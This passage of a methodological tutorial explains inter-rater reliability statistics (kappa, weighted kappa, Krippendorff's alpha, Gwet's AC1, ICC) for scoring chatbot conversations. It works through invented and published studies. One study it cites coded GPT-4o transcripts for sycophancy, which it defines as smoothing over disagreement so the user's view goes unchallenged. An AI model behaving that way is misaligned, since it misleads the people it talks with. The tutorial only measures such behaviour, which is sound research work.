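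If the allocation was unbalanced, researchers can subtract the estimated difference afterwards. In the empathy study, they would take 0.24 off A's scores. This assumes that A is as lenient on the conversations that B didn't read as on the ones they both read. The correction is also imprecise, because the true difference could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.43.

Subtracting the difference in leniency works for averages but not for single scores. Taking 0.24 off all of A's scores turns 30 exact matches into differences of 0.24, and the mean absolute difference rises from 0.44 to 0.54. Leniency accounts for only 11% of the squared differences between the two clinicians. The rest is disagreement about particular conversations, which subtracting a constant can't remove.

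A riskier version of the same idea, which needs no shared conversations, is to subtract each rater's own average from that rater's scores. Researchers sometimes also divide by the rater's standard deviation, which gives z-scores. Both methods assume that all raters read equally good conversations. If A read only X and B only Y, subtracting the averages would give both chatbots an average of zero and erase any real difference between them. Riley and colleagues recommend z-scores only weakly, because z-scores helped most in studies that had not followed their other advice. In the English–German data, z-scores made studies with very unequal workloads more stable, but still less stable than balanced studies.

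#### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model uses all the ratings at once. It adds $\mu_s$, the average of system $s$, to the earlier equation for a single score:

$$x_{ijs} = \mu_s + q_i + l_j + e_{ij}$$

Here $q_i$ is how far the conversation lies above or below its system's average, while $l_j$ is still the rater's leniency and $e_{ij}$ is still everything else. The model treats the $q_i$ as random draws from one distribution, so conversations that only one person scored also provide some information. With many raters, it can treat leniency the same way, which pulls extreme estimates based on a few conversations towards the average. Two raters are too few for that, so the difference in their leniency has to be estimated as a single fixed value.

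Researchers can add a separate term for each combination of rater and system to allow for a rater who is strict with only one system. Every rater then has to score a reasonable number of conversations from every system. The basic model treats the steps on the scale as equal in size, but an ordinal model with thresholds can include the same terms.

#### Many-facet Rasch models

Educational testing has its own method, the many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre published in 1989. It describes the choice between neighbouring scores. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on tests of how well people use AI, gives the general formula. For one rater, one conversation and one question, it amounts to

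$$\ln \frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = q - d - r - t_k$$

where $P(k)$ is the probability that the rater gives the score $k$. The quality of the conversation is $q$, the difficulty of scoring well on the question is $d$, the severity of the rater is $r$, and $t_k$ is the threshold for reaching score $k$ from the score below.

Suppose a rater with a severity of 0 is equally likely to give a conversation a 3 or a 4. For a rater with a severity of 0.5, the odds of a 4 rather than a 3 are about 0.61 instead of 1, so this rater gives the 4 about 38% of the time when choosing between the two. Severity changes the score by fewer points when a conversation is so good that nearly everyone gives it a 5, and subtracting a fixed 0.24 doesn't account for this.

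Correcting for rater effects can change a ranking. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied the model to scores that 15 raters gave to news summaries from 19 sources, most of them language models. T5 had the highest raw average among the language models, but after correction two models trained on human preferences overtook it. One of the two had received many of its scores from an unusually severe rater who also favoured the middle of the scale.

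The corrected ranking is uncertain. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish couldn't estimate a single model that included the sources, so they fitted the model to each source separately. Separate fits don't automatically share a zero point, so comparing their results is risky. The raters' severity also seemed to vary from one source to another, though the estimates often rested on few ratings. The researchers call the work a proof of concept, and it is better evidence that raw rankings can be fragile than that the corrected one is right.

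Their version of the model gives each rater separate thresholds, so it can represent raters who avoid part of the scale, as GPT-5.2 avoided 0 in *CoMPASS*. But it can't recover a distinction that a rater never made. If GPT-5.2 gave a 1 to both a firm boundary and a neutral reply, no model can distinguish the two from its scores.

Most Rasch models assume that a rater is equally severe with everything. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticises this assumption and a related one, that severity doesn't depend on the order in which a rater sees the material. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) relaxed the assumption of equal severity by adding a term for each combination of rater and kind of material. They had nine language models rate social media comments for hate speech and found that 82 of the 126 terms differed significantly from zero. All nine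 models, for example, flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their general severity would predict. But this analysis used up to 5,990 comments with ten questions each, far more material than most studies can ask clinicians to rate.

#### Recalibration

Researchers can also try to remove the difference by recalibrating the raters during the study and clarifying the anchors. But this changes the scale partway through, so the raters would have to rescore the earlier conversations to keep the scores comparable.

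Recalibration is based on the assumption that the difference comes from unclear instructions. If two clinicians disagree about what good care is, a recalibration meeting may only persuade one of them to score like the other.

In Chen and colleagues' study, the rubric's wording does seem to have caused disagreement. Two automated raters often differed over whether a reply scored 1 or 2 for goal persistence, with a kappa of 0.33 at that boundary, and one was systematically harsher. The researchers then rewrote the rubric so that a rater could give a 2 or 3 only after quoting the words that kept change under discussion, and the kappa rose to 0.60. The two kappas come from different sets of replies, but the second set doesn't seem to have been easier to score, since agreement on relational attunement, whose rubric hadn't changed, fell from 0.86 to 0.74. Quoting evidence doesn't remove every difference,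 though. Yang and colleagues also had their raters record a supporting passage for each score, and the two students still differed over TheraMind.

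## Agreement corrected for chance

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 of ChatGPT's replies to people in distress, and that they agreed on whether a reply was desirable or undesirable 71% to 77% of the time. The report doesn't give the share of replies they judged desirable, so readers can't tell how far this agreement exceeds chance.

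Suppose two clinicians judge the same 100 replies and agree on 74, the middle of OpenAI's range. The table shows two ways this could happen. Expected agreement is the number of replies they would agree on by chance, given each clinician's totals.

| Replies each clinician calls desirable | Both say desirable | Both say undesirable | They disagree | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
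| 50 | 37 | 37 | 26 | 50 | 0.48 |
| 85 | 72 | 2 | 26 | 74.5 | −0.02 |

If two clinicians agree on 74% of replies, kappa is 0.48 when each calls half the replies desirable and about zero when each calls 85% desirable. In the first case, when one clinician objects to a reply, the other also objects 37 times out of 50. In the second, the other also objects 2 times out of 15, which is no better than chance.

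OpenAI's clinicians were probably closer to the even split, because the company tested its models on conversations it had picked for being difficult. But the share of bad replies must have differed between models, since the clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. If they objected to 40% of GPT-4o's replies and 22% of GPT-5's, and agreed 74% of the time on both, kappa would be 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.24 for GPT-5. The clinicians would seem to have become worse judges, though the drop in kappa would come only from the change of chatbot.

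### Cohen's kappa

The psychologist Jacob Cohen published kappa in 1960. It is calculated from the agreement that two raters reached, $p_o$, and the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$. For clinicians A and B in the invented empathy study, $p_o$ is 0.60.

Cohen's $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two raters scored independently, each giving every score at their usual rate. It is calculated by multiplying the raters' rates for each score and adding the products. For A and B, it is about 33%.

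| Score | A's rate | B's rate | Both by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 24% | 9.6% |
| 4 | 40% | 48% | 19.2% |
| 3 | 16% | 24% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 4% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0.0% |
| Total | | | 32.8% |

Kappa is the improvement on chance divided by the largest improvement possible:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.60 - 0.328}{1 - 0.328} = \frac{0.272}{0.672} = 0.40$$

A and B's agreement was therefore 40% of the way from the level expected by chance to perfect agreement. This doesn't mean they agreed on 40% of the conversations or guessed on the rest.

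The estimate is imprecise. A simple formula for the 95% interval treats the chance term as known:

$$0.40 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{50 \times 0.672^2}}$$

The interval runs from about 0.20 to 0.61. Kappa has a wider margin of error than percentage agreement (20 points here against 14) because the formula divides the uncertainty by $1 - p_e$. Researchers need more conversations for a usable estimate as chance agreement approaches 100%.

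### Small and large disagreements

Cohen's original kappa counts a disagreement between 4 and 5 as heavily as one between 1 and 5. That suits categories with no order, such as diagnoses, but it doesn't reflect how rarely raters A and B disagreed by much.

| Gap between the two scores | Conversations in the study | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 16.4 |
| 1 point | 18 | 23.8 |
| 2 points | 2 | 8.5 |
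| 3 points | 0 | 1.3 |

The clinicians disagreed 20 times, compared with about 34 expected by chance. Only two of those disagreements were larger gaps, compared with nearly ten expected.

Weighted kappa, which Cohen added in 1968, counts large gaps more heavily. The usual version squares each gap, so a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point one. The squared gaps in the study add up to 18 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 26, while the chance column gives about 69.3. Quadratic-weighted kappa is

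$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{26}{69.3} = 0.62$$

Weighting gaps by their size instead of their squared size gives a kappa of 0.51. The same 50 pairs of scores give 0.40, 0.51 or 0.62, depending only on how much small disagreements count relative to large ones. Readers need to know the weights to interpret a reported kappa.

Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, also compares observed with expected disagreement:

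$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

With squared differences, $D_o$ is the average squared gap between two scores for the same conversation, which is 26/50 = 0.52. For $D_e$, researchers pool all 100 scores and average the squared gap over every pair, which gives 1.37. Alpha is 1 − 0.52/1.37 = 0.62. If any difference counts as complete disagreement, alpha is 0.40, like unweighted kappa.

Kappa and alpha differ in how they estimate chance agreement. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* describes the same difference between Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi, an older coefficient that alpha extends. Cohen used each rater's own rates, while Scott assumed that both raters have the same rates. Because alpha pools the scores, a difference in leniency between A and B counts fully as disagreement, although here the difference is too small to change the second decimal place.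 Alpha also works with any number of raters and with gaps in the data, so if a third clinician had scored 20 of the conversations, the researchers could include those scores. The 200 conversations that only one clinician read would still contribute nothing, because they have no second score to compare.

Unweighted kappa is better when each score leads to a different action, or when the answers include an option such as "not applicable" that has no place in the order. The weighted versions suit a study that will average the scores to compare chatbots, since a 4 in place of a 5 changes an average only slightly. However, squaring the gaps between ratings treats the points on the scale as evenly spaced.

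If only one boundary matters, researchers can merge the scores on either side of it before calculating kappa. For A and B, splitting the scale into 1–2 and 3–5 gives 96% agreement and a kappa of 0.48. But that kappa depends on a single conversation that both clinicians scored 2, and its margin of error is about ±0.7, so researchers can learn almost nothing from it.

Weighting matters little when raters use only a few neighbouring scores. In *Do large language models differ in their pharmacology-related response quality*, two evaluators rated chatbots' answers to questions about medicines in oral surgery. They agreed exactly on 91.0% of 324 answers and never differed by more than a point. Kappa was 0.804 unweighted and 0.827 with quadratic weights. For multiple-choice questions, both versions of kappa were 0.691, as they must be equal if both evaluators used only two neighbouring scores.

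### High agreement with a low kappa

When nearly all conversations get the same score, chance agreement is high. A few disagreements can then bring observed agreement down to the level expected by chance, so kappa can be near zero even when two raters agree on more than 90% of cases. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox.

For *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had people talk aloud with GPT-4o about feminism, then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to code the transcripts. To check Gemini's coding, one of the researchers also coded 19 of the transcripts. Two of the codes were validation (enthusiastic praise for the user's insight) and sycophancy (smoothing over disagreement so much that the user's opinion goes unchallenged).

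| Code | Both found it | Only one found it | Neither found it | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 18 | 1 | 0 | 94.7% | 0.00 |
| Sycophancy | 17 | 1 | 1 | 94.7% | 0.64 |

The researcher and the model disagreed about one transcript for each of two codes. Kappa was 0.00 for one code and 0.64 for the other, and the entire difference comes from one transcript that both considered free of sycophancy. Both found a third code, reframing the user's point, in all 19 transcripts, which makes the formula for kappa zero divided by zero.

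Frantzi and colleagues regard the automated rater as reliable on sycophancy, their main interest. The kappa of 0.64 is weak support for this because it depends on one transcript. A second member of the team coded the same transcripts and found sycophancy in all 19, while the model found it in 17, so agreement was 89.5% but kappa was 0.00. With only 19 transcripts, nearly all of them sycophantic, the study can't show whether the model would recognise a conversation without sycophancy.

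The same thing happened in Xia and colleagues' study of AI feedback on chemistry answers. Two coders scored each piece of feedback from 0 to 2 on ten items, including these five.

| Item | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive tone | 89.0% | 0.82 |
| Clear guidance for improvement | 97.6% | −0.01 |
| Accessible language | 98.8% | 0.66 |
| No scientific errors | 98.8% | Not estimable |
| Correct terminology | 100.0% | Not estimable |

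Of the five items, tone has the lowest agreement but the highest kappa. The coders' scores for tone evidently varied, so they had many chances to disagree and mostly didn't. The percentages fit a set of 82 pieces of feedback, so 98.8% agreement is a single disagreement. For accessible language, a kappa of 0.66 results if both coders marked down the same piece and one of them also marked down another. For guidance, a kappa of −0.01 results if each coder marked down one piece, but not the same one.

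Xia and colleagues couldn't estimate kappa for five of the ten items. Kappa is undefined only when both coders give every piece the same single score. If one coder gives every piece the same score and the other differs on one piece, kappa is exactly zero, although some software doesn't calculate it. Neither result is evidence that the coders were careless. The feedback was almost uniformly good, so the sample can't establish whether they would have noticed bad feedback.

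### Other definitions of chance

Several coefficients use the formula for Cohen's kappa with a different chance term. Statisticians designed two of them, prevalence-adjusted kappa and Gwet's AC1, partly to avoid the low values that Cohen's kappa can give when raters agree often but most ratings fall in one category.

Prevalence-adjusted kappa (PABAK) assumes that a rater who ignores the conversation is equally likely to choose any score. Chance agreement on a five-point scale is then always 20%, and the coefficient for A and B is (0.60 − 0.20)/0.80 = 0.50. With two categories, PABAK equals twice the proportion of agreement minus one, so it only puts that proportion on another scale.

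Kilem Gwet, a statistician, devised AC1. He presents it in AgreeStat's *Constructing Agreement Coefficients* as a "paradox-resistant alternative" to kappa. AC1 assumes that raters judge some cases properly and guess on others, choosing evenly among the categories when they guess. Nobody can observe which cases are guesses, so Gwet estimated their frequency from how widely the scores are spread. In the notation of *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the chance term is

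$$p_e = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k(1-\pi_k)$$

where $K$ is the number of categories and $\pi_k$ is the share of all scores that fall in category $k$. In the empathy study, 32% of the 100 scores are 5s, 44% are 4s, 20% are 3s and 4% are 2s. The sum is 0.662, chance agreement is 0.662/4 = 0.166, and AC1 is (0.60 − 0.166)/(1 − 0.166) = 0.52.

| Coefficient | What the raters do by chance | Chance agreement | Value for A and B |
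|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Each scores at their own usual rates | 32.8% | 0.40 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, unweighted | Both draw scores from one pool | 33.1% | 0.40 |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | Both choose every score equally often | 20.0% | 0.50 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Both guess evenly, but only on some cases | 16.6% | 0.52 |

Each of these assumptions is odd. Cohen's kappa implies that an expert who gives many 4s would also give many 4s when guessing. Prevalence-adjusted kappa assumes that guesses are spread evenly over all the scores, including 1, which neither A nor B ever gave. If the scale had started at 2, their scores would have been the same, but prevalence-adjusted kappa would have fallen from 0.50 to 0.47 and AC1 from 0.52 to 0.49. Gwet's formula also implies that about 83% of the empathy ratings involved guessing, merely because the scores were spread over several points.

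The choice matters most when one category dominates. The next table returns to two clinicians who agree on 74% of replies.

| Share each calls desirable | Kappa | Prevalence-adjusted kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 70% | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 85% | −0.02 | 0.48 | 0.65 |

If observed agreement stays the same while the replies become more uniform, kappa falls, AC1 rises and prevalence-adjusted kappa doesn't change. The rise in AC1 is hard to defend. Two clinicians who each called a random 85% of replies desirable without reading them would agree 74.5% of the time and have an AC1 of 0.66. AC1 is therefore unreliable for detecting inattentive raters in skewed data.

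The gap is even wider between weighted kappa and AC2, the weighted form of AC1 for ordered scales. With quadratic weights, A and B have an AC2 of 0.91 and a weighted kappa of 0.62. A one-point disagreement gets 15/16 of full credit under these weights, so the clinicians' weighted agreement is about 97%. The agreement expected by chance is 91% under kappa, which bases it on their scoring habits, but 62% under AC2. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* states that AC1 and kappa values can't be compared, so verbal labels devised for kappa don't apply to AC1.

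Nepal and colleagues added prevalence-adjusted kappa to their study of the career-advice chatbot because two of their codes were rare. One was "challenge", for messages in which the chatbot raised a doubt that the user hadn't. On 100 messages, the two coders had a kappa of 0.34 for this code and a prevalence-adjusted kappa of 0.86. For "insight", the other rare code, the figures were 0.54 and 0.76. The two coefficients were the same for common codes such as "validation" (0.72 on both).

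Nepal and colleagues describe the adjusted version as correcting for rarity, but it doesn't show that the coders could recognise a challenge. Suppose two people coded 100 messages, both marked the same two as challenges, one of them marked seven more, and neither marked the other 91. They would get both figures for that code, agreeing on 93 messages overall but on only two of the nine that either of them marked. The 0.86 would reflect how often they agreed that a message contained no challenge. Nepal and colleagues do report both figures and say that challenge was the hardest judgement in their codebook. They also appropriately used a weighted kappa for ratings from 1 to 5 of how certain users sounded, and it was 0.79.

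### The dispute over skewed scores

Feinstein and Cicchetti's *High agreement but low kappa* (1990) is the standard statement of the paradox that raters can agree on most cases and still have a low kappa. Their case against kappa, which later critics extended, starts from the premise that a measure of agreement should depend on the raters and not on the cases they receive. Kappa does depend on the cases, because its chance term rises as they become more alike. If a chatbot improves between January and June, so that more of its conversations deserve the same rating, two clinicians who judge equally well in both months will have a lower kappa in June.

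Critics also reject the definition of chance agreement behind this. They argue that if an expert gives 90% of conversations a 5 because 90% deserve it, that rate describes the conversations, and treating it as a tendency to guess 5 subtracts agreement that came from accurate rating. Gwet (2008) based AC1 on this objection, arguing in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* that only random ratings can produce chance agreement.

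Feinstein and Cicchetti described a second paradox, in which raters who differ more in their overall rates can have a higher kappa. Suppose two pairs of clinicians each agree on 70% of replies. In the first pair, both clinicians call 70% of the replies desirable, and their kappa is 0.29. In the second pair, one clinician calls 70% desirable and the other only 50%, so they disagree about how good the chatbot is, but their kappa is higher, at 0.40.

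Byrt, Bishop and Carlin (1993) separated the two effects in *Bias, prevalence and kappa*. For two categories,

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{PABAK} - P^2 + B^2}{1 - P^2 + B^2}$$

where $P$ is the share of cases that both raters call desirable minus the share that both call undesirable, and $B$ is the difference between the raters' overall rates. For the clinicians who each called 85% of replies desirable, $P$ is 0.72 − 0.02 = 0.70 and $B$ is zero, so kappa is (0.48 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49) = −0.02. Skew pulled kappa down from 0.48 to about zero. Byrt and colleagues wanted researchers to report these components next to kappa, which is more cautious than replacing it.

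Defenders of kappa and alpha argue that researchers collect ratings to tell good conversations from bad ones, so ratings are reliable only if they do this consistently. If both raters give every conversation a 5, the scores don't show whether the raters carefully judged excellent conversations or would have given anything a 5. Krippendorff (2013) argues in *A dissenting view on so-called paradoxes of reliability coefficients* that without variation there is no evidence of reliability, however high the agreement. Vach (2005) reaches a similar conclusion about kappa in *The dependence of Cohen's kappa on the prevalence does not matter*. Agreement is easier to reach when one category dominates, so any measure that corrects for chance must require more agreement in that case.

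Kappa's critics and defenders accept the same arithmetic but disagree about whether the lopsided scores came from the conversations or from the raters, and a lopsided sample can't settle that. Using AC1 in effect assumes they came from the conversations, while using kappa assumes they came from the raters. The critics are therefore right that a kappa near zero doesn't prove bad judgement, and the defenders are right that 95% agreement on a nearly uniform set doesn't prove good judgement.

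For safety ratings the defenders have the stronger case, because the purpose is usually to find the few conversations that went wrong. A coefficient that stays high when two clinicians never object to the same reply is little use for finding them. The better remedy for a low kappa on skewed data is to collect more of the rare cases, as Nepal, Heo and colleagues did in their study of chatbots and suicidal users, and to report specific agreement on them. A kappa from such an enriched sample applies to that mixture of cases, and the same raters would have a lower one on ordinary conversations.

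### A test against known reliability

Most of the dispute has relied on algebra and invented tables, but Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment, reported in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*. More than 300 people in 53 cities judged online which of several bars was longest. The researchers had drawn the bars, so they knew every right answer. They varied the difficulty by making the two longest bars differ by one to eight pixels. They also varied the number of categories from two to eight, and the balance of right answers from 50:50 to 99:1. From 9,950 pairs of judgements they assembled 384 rating sessions of 100 pairs each.

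Zhao and colleagues reasoned that someone who couldn't tell which of the two longest bars was longer would pick either with equal probability. Two people who guess will then agree on the wrong bar as often as on the right one, so doubling the number of wrong agreements gives the total agreement due to guessing. They subtracted this from all agreement to get what they call true reliability, and compared seven coefficients with it. The table shows five of them, including prevalence-adjusted kappa, which Zhao and colleagues call by an older name, Bennett's S.

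| Measure | Average | Share of variation in true reliability explained | Average at 50:50 | Average at 99:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reliability | 0.56 | | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Percentage agreement | 0.69 | 84% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.60 | 72% | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.56 | 69% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.24 | 31% | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.24 | 31% | 0.37 | 0.05 |

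Kappa and alpha did worst, falling by almost nine-tenths between the balanced and the most skewed sessions, although people guessed no more often in the skewed ones. Agreement from guessing rose with difficulty, from 2% in the easiest sessions to 38% in the hardest, while kappa's estimate of chance agreement fell from 63% to 51%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that researchers should trust percentage agreement and AC1 more than they do, and be more cautious with kappa and alpha.

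The result is good evidence that kappa's chance term doesn't measure how much people guess. It is weaker evidence that kappa measures reliability badly, because the experiment defined true reliability as percentage agreement with the guesses removed. That definition ensured that percentage agreement would do well as long as guessing was modest, and guessing averaged 13%.

A simple calculation shows why kappa changed with the mix of cases. Suppose two raters sort cases into two categories, and each is right 81% of the time in either category, independently of the other. They agree on 69% of cases whatever the mix. Their kappa is 0.38 in a 50:50 set and 0.02 in a 99:1 set, close to the averages in the experiment. In the 99:1 set, each rater assigns about 20% of the cases to the rare category, and 96% of those verdicts are wrong. If the rare category were "dangerous reply", almost every alarm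 would be false, and a second rater would confirm an alarm hardly more often than by chance. The raters are as skilled as before, but their verdicts on the rare category are nearly worthless, so a kappa close to zero describes those verdicts fairly.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that judging bars doesn't represent all tasks and that each session had only two raters, and they say others should repeat the experiment. A bar has a correct length, so when two people disagree about it, at least one is wrong. Two clinicians, however, may disagree about empathy because they hold different standards, without either of them guessing. None of the chance corrections handles that kind of disagreement separately.

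### The automated rater in SAFE-Teen

SAFE-Teen, the test of chatbots with simulated teenagers published in November 2026, shows how much a high percentage of agreement can depend on one answer being common. Mock and colleagues needed a language model to score 32,555 conversations, far more than their clinicians could read. They tested two candidates against the clinicians' ratings of 30 conversations. On the 612 judgements that had a clinician majority, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which they chose, matched the majority 91% of the time, with an alpha of 0.63. GPT-6.1 Sol matched it 89% of the time, with an alpha of 0.52.

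Most of the answers were "does not apply", since a conversation about eating disorders, say, gives no occasion to check the rules on romantic role play. If alpha treated the four possible answers as unordered, 91% agreement and an alpha of 0.63 imply chance agreement of about 76%, which would happen if roughly 86% of the answers were "does not apply". An automated rater that always gave this answer would then have matched the clinicians on about 86% of the judgements without ever finding a criterion to assess. The difference between 91% and 89% is considerable relative to that baseline, which is why alpha separates the two models more clearly than the percentages do.

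Mock and colleagues also calculated alpha for only the judgements in which both the clinicians' majority and the model rated the chatbot's behaviour met, partly met or missed. Sonnet's alpha was 0.66 on 58 judgements, and GPT-6.1 Sol's was 0.51 on 53. These figures are more relevant to the study's results, because its failure rates count only criteria that applied. But 58 judgements are fewer than three for each of the test's 22 criteria, too few to show whether the model is good at recognising, for instance, an indirect hint of suicide. The 58 also exclude every case in which the model and the clinicians disagreed about whether a criterion applied, which Mock and colleagues say was most of the disagreement.

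The three clinicians had an alpha of only 0.55 with one another, while the model had an alpha of 0.63 with their majority answer. The higher figure doesn't show that the model is a better judge than a clinician, because a majority smooths out individual opinions and the figure excludes the 46 judgements on which all three clinicians gave different answers. A fairer test would compare the model with each clinician separately, on all 658 judgements, and then compare the result with the agreement between pairs of clinicians.

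## The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how much of the variation in scores comes from the conversations rather than from the raters, whereas percentage agreement and kappa depend on how often two raters' scores match. In the invented empathy study the ICC is 0.63, very close to the quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.62. Both weight a disagreement by the square of its size and treat the steps on the scale as equal, and their values are nearly the same when there are many conversations.

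### Three sources of variation

The ICC rests on the same equation as the design of the overlap. A score is the sum of the conversation's own level $q_i$, the rater's leniency $l_j$ and a remainder $e_{ij}$. If these three parts are unrelated, their variances add up to the variance of the scores, and the ICC is the first part's share:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_q}{\sigma^2_q + \sigma^2_l + \sigma^2_e}$$

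With two raters, the three variance components can be estimated from the covariance of their scores and the variance and mean of their differences. The scores of clinicians A and B covary only because both rate the same conversations, so their covariance, 0.44, estimates $\sigma^2_q$. Subtracting B's score from A's removes the conversation's level and leaves two remainders and a constant difference in leniency. The variance of these differences is 0.47, so each remainder has an estimated variance of half that, 0.24. The mean difference between the clinicians is 0.24 points. Half its square is 0.029, but chance would produce about 0.005 even if the clinicians were equally lenient, and subtracting this gives a leniency component of 0.02.

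| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation's own level | 0.44 | 63% |
| Leniency | 0.02 | 3% |
| Remainder | 0.24 | 34% |

The remainder includes both lapses of attention and real differences of opinion about a particular conversation. Each clinician scored each conversation only once, so the researchers can't separate the two. They could do so by having A and B rescore some conversations a few weeks later.

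### Agreement or consistency, one rater or several

Studies report several statistics under the name ICC. The formula above measures absolute agreement, so a difference in leniency counts as error. The consistency form excludes that difference, which gives 0.44/(0.44 + 0.24), or 0.65. A and B are about equally lenient, so the two forms give similar values. But if B had given every conversation one point less than A, the consistency ICC would be 1 and the agreement ICC would be 0.59.

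The right form depends on how the scores will be used. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark (2022), in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, recommend the agreement form when the scores will be compared with a fixed standard, such as a rule that a chatbot must average 4 before release. They recommend the consistency form when only the differences between conversations matter, as in a ranking or a correlation. Researchers can choose between the two only if each rater scores several conversations, because otherwise a rater's leniency can't be separated from the remaining variation.

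The figure also depends on whether it describes one rater's score or an average. Averaging the scores of $k$ raters divides the leniency and remainder variances by $k$, because the raters' errors partly cancel. The Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists have used for over a century, gives the result directly from the single-rater ICC:

$$\text{ICC}_k = \frac{k \times \text{ICC}_1}{1 + (k-1)\,\text{ICC}_1}$$

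| Raters averaged | Agreement | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

The rows for three and five raters assume that any further clinicians would differ from A and B about as much as A and B differ from each other. All the figures are also imprecise because they come from only 50 conversations. The 95% interval for the single-rater consistency ICC, for example, is about 0.46 to 0.79.

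### Reporting the wrong number of raters

Statistical software often prints the single-rater and averaged figures side by side, and the averaged one is always higher when the ICC is above zero. In the empathy study, 0.77 is the reliability of the average of A's and B's scores, which exists for only 50 of the 250 conversations. The other 200 have one score each, with a reliability of 0.63, so it would be an error to report 0.77 as the reliability of the scores.

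The mistake is easy to make because two clinicians did take part in the reliability check. The guidelines by ten Hove and colleagues distinguish the reliability check from the later use of the scores. Researchers need at least two raters per conversation to estimate an ICC, but if one person will do the rating afterwards, they should report the single-rater form.

The ICC for a single rater can be much lower than the ICC for an average of several raters. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark (2025), in *How to Estimate Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Interrater Reliability*, analyse ratings of how well 29 student clinicians talked with patients about their future care. Each student received scores from two of the six raters. The agreement ICC is 0.72 for one rater, 0.83 for the average of two and 0.94 for the average of all six. No student had six ratings, and in practice a single rater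 will assess each student, so 0.72 is the relevant figure.

An overestimated ICC also distorts later analyses. Unreliable scores weaken any correlation, multiplying it by roughly the square root of their reliability. If the true correlation between chatbots' empathy and users' mood afterwards were 0.50, single ratings with a reliability of 0.63 would give about 0.40. Researchers who corrected for this using a reliability of 0.77 would get 0.45.

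### Estimating the ICC from a partial overlap

The empathy researchers might average the two scores where they have them and use single scores elsewhere. The guidelines cover this with a real study of parents playing with their one-year-old children. Four raters all scored about 20% of the parents, and one rater scored each of the others. For comparisons between parents, ten Hove and colleagues recommend

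$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_q}{\sigma^2_q + Q\,\sigma^2_l + \sigma^2_e/\hat{k}}$$

Here $\hat{k}$ is the harmonic mean of the number of ratings per conversation, which is the number of conversations divided by the sum of $1/k$ over them, where $k$ is the number of ratings a conversation received. $Q$ measures how much the set of raters changes from one conversation to another. If every rater rates every conversation, $Q$ is zero and the formula gives the consistency ICC. As the overlap shrinks, differences in raters' leniency affect the comparisons between conversations more, and with no overlap the consistency and agreement forms are the same.

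In the empathy study, $\hat{k}$ is 250/(200 + 25) = 1.11 and $Q$ is 0.40, so the ICC is 0.67. The 50 extra ratings raise the reliability of the whole set only from 0.63 to 0.67. In the study of parents, $\hat{k}$ is only 1.18, even though a fifth of the parents had four ratings. If its ratings varied as A's and B's do, the average of four ratings would have an ICC of 0.87, but the scores used in the analysis would have an ICC of about 0.67.

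#### Fixed and random raters

Researchers can treat their raters as "fixed", meaning that A and B are the only raters of interest, or as "random", meaning that A and B are a sample of the clinicians who could have done the job. Shrout and Fleiss, whose 1979 classification of ICCs became standard, paired random raters with agreement and fixed raters with consistency, which often causes confusion. The two choices are separate, so researchers can measure consistency while treating their raters as random.

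Ten Hove and colleagues argue that raters should seldom, if ever, count as fixed. A study rarely includes all possible raters, and few studies can have every rater rate everything, which the fixed form requires. Their main objection is that an ICC shows how well scores generalise to other raters, so it has no clear meaning if there are no others. They argue that even US Supreme Court justices should not count as fixed, because the court's membership does change, though slowly. Parents who rate their own child cannot be replaced, but an ICC is the wrong statistic for them because nobody wants to generalise to other raters.

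This is persuasive for chatbot evaluations, because readers want to know whether other clinicians would have given similar scores. But the formula treats A and B as a random sample of clinicians, which they may not be. If they trained together, as the VERA-MH clinicians did, the ICC will probably overstate agreement among clinicians in general. The leniency component of 0.02 is also weak evidence about how much clinicians differ, since it comes from a single difference between two people. Ten Hove and colleagues say that accurate estimates need at least three raters.

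#### The 2025 simulation

The traditional way to calculate an ICC is an analysis of variance on a table in which every rater has scored everything. Standard software can't do this properly when the table has gaps. In their 2025 paper, ten Hove and colleagues used simulated data, for which they knew the true ICC, to compare three newer methods with the traditional one. They varied five things:

- the pool of raters (3, 5 or 10)
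- the number of raters per subject (2 or 3)
- the number of subjects (30 or 200)
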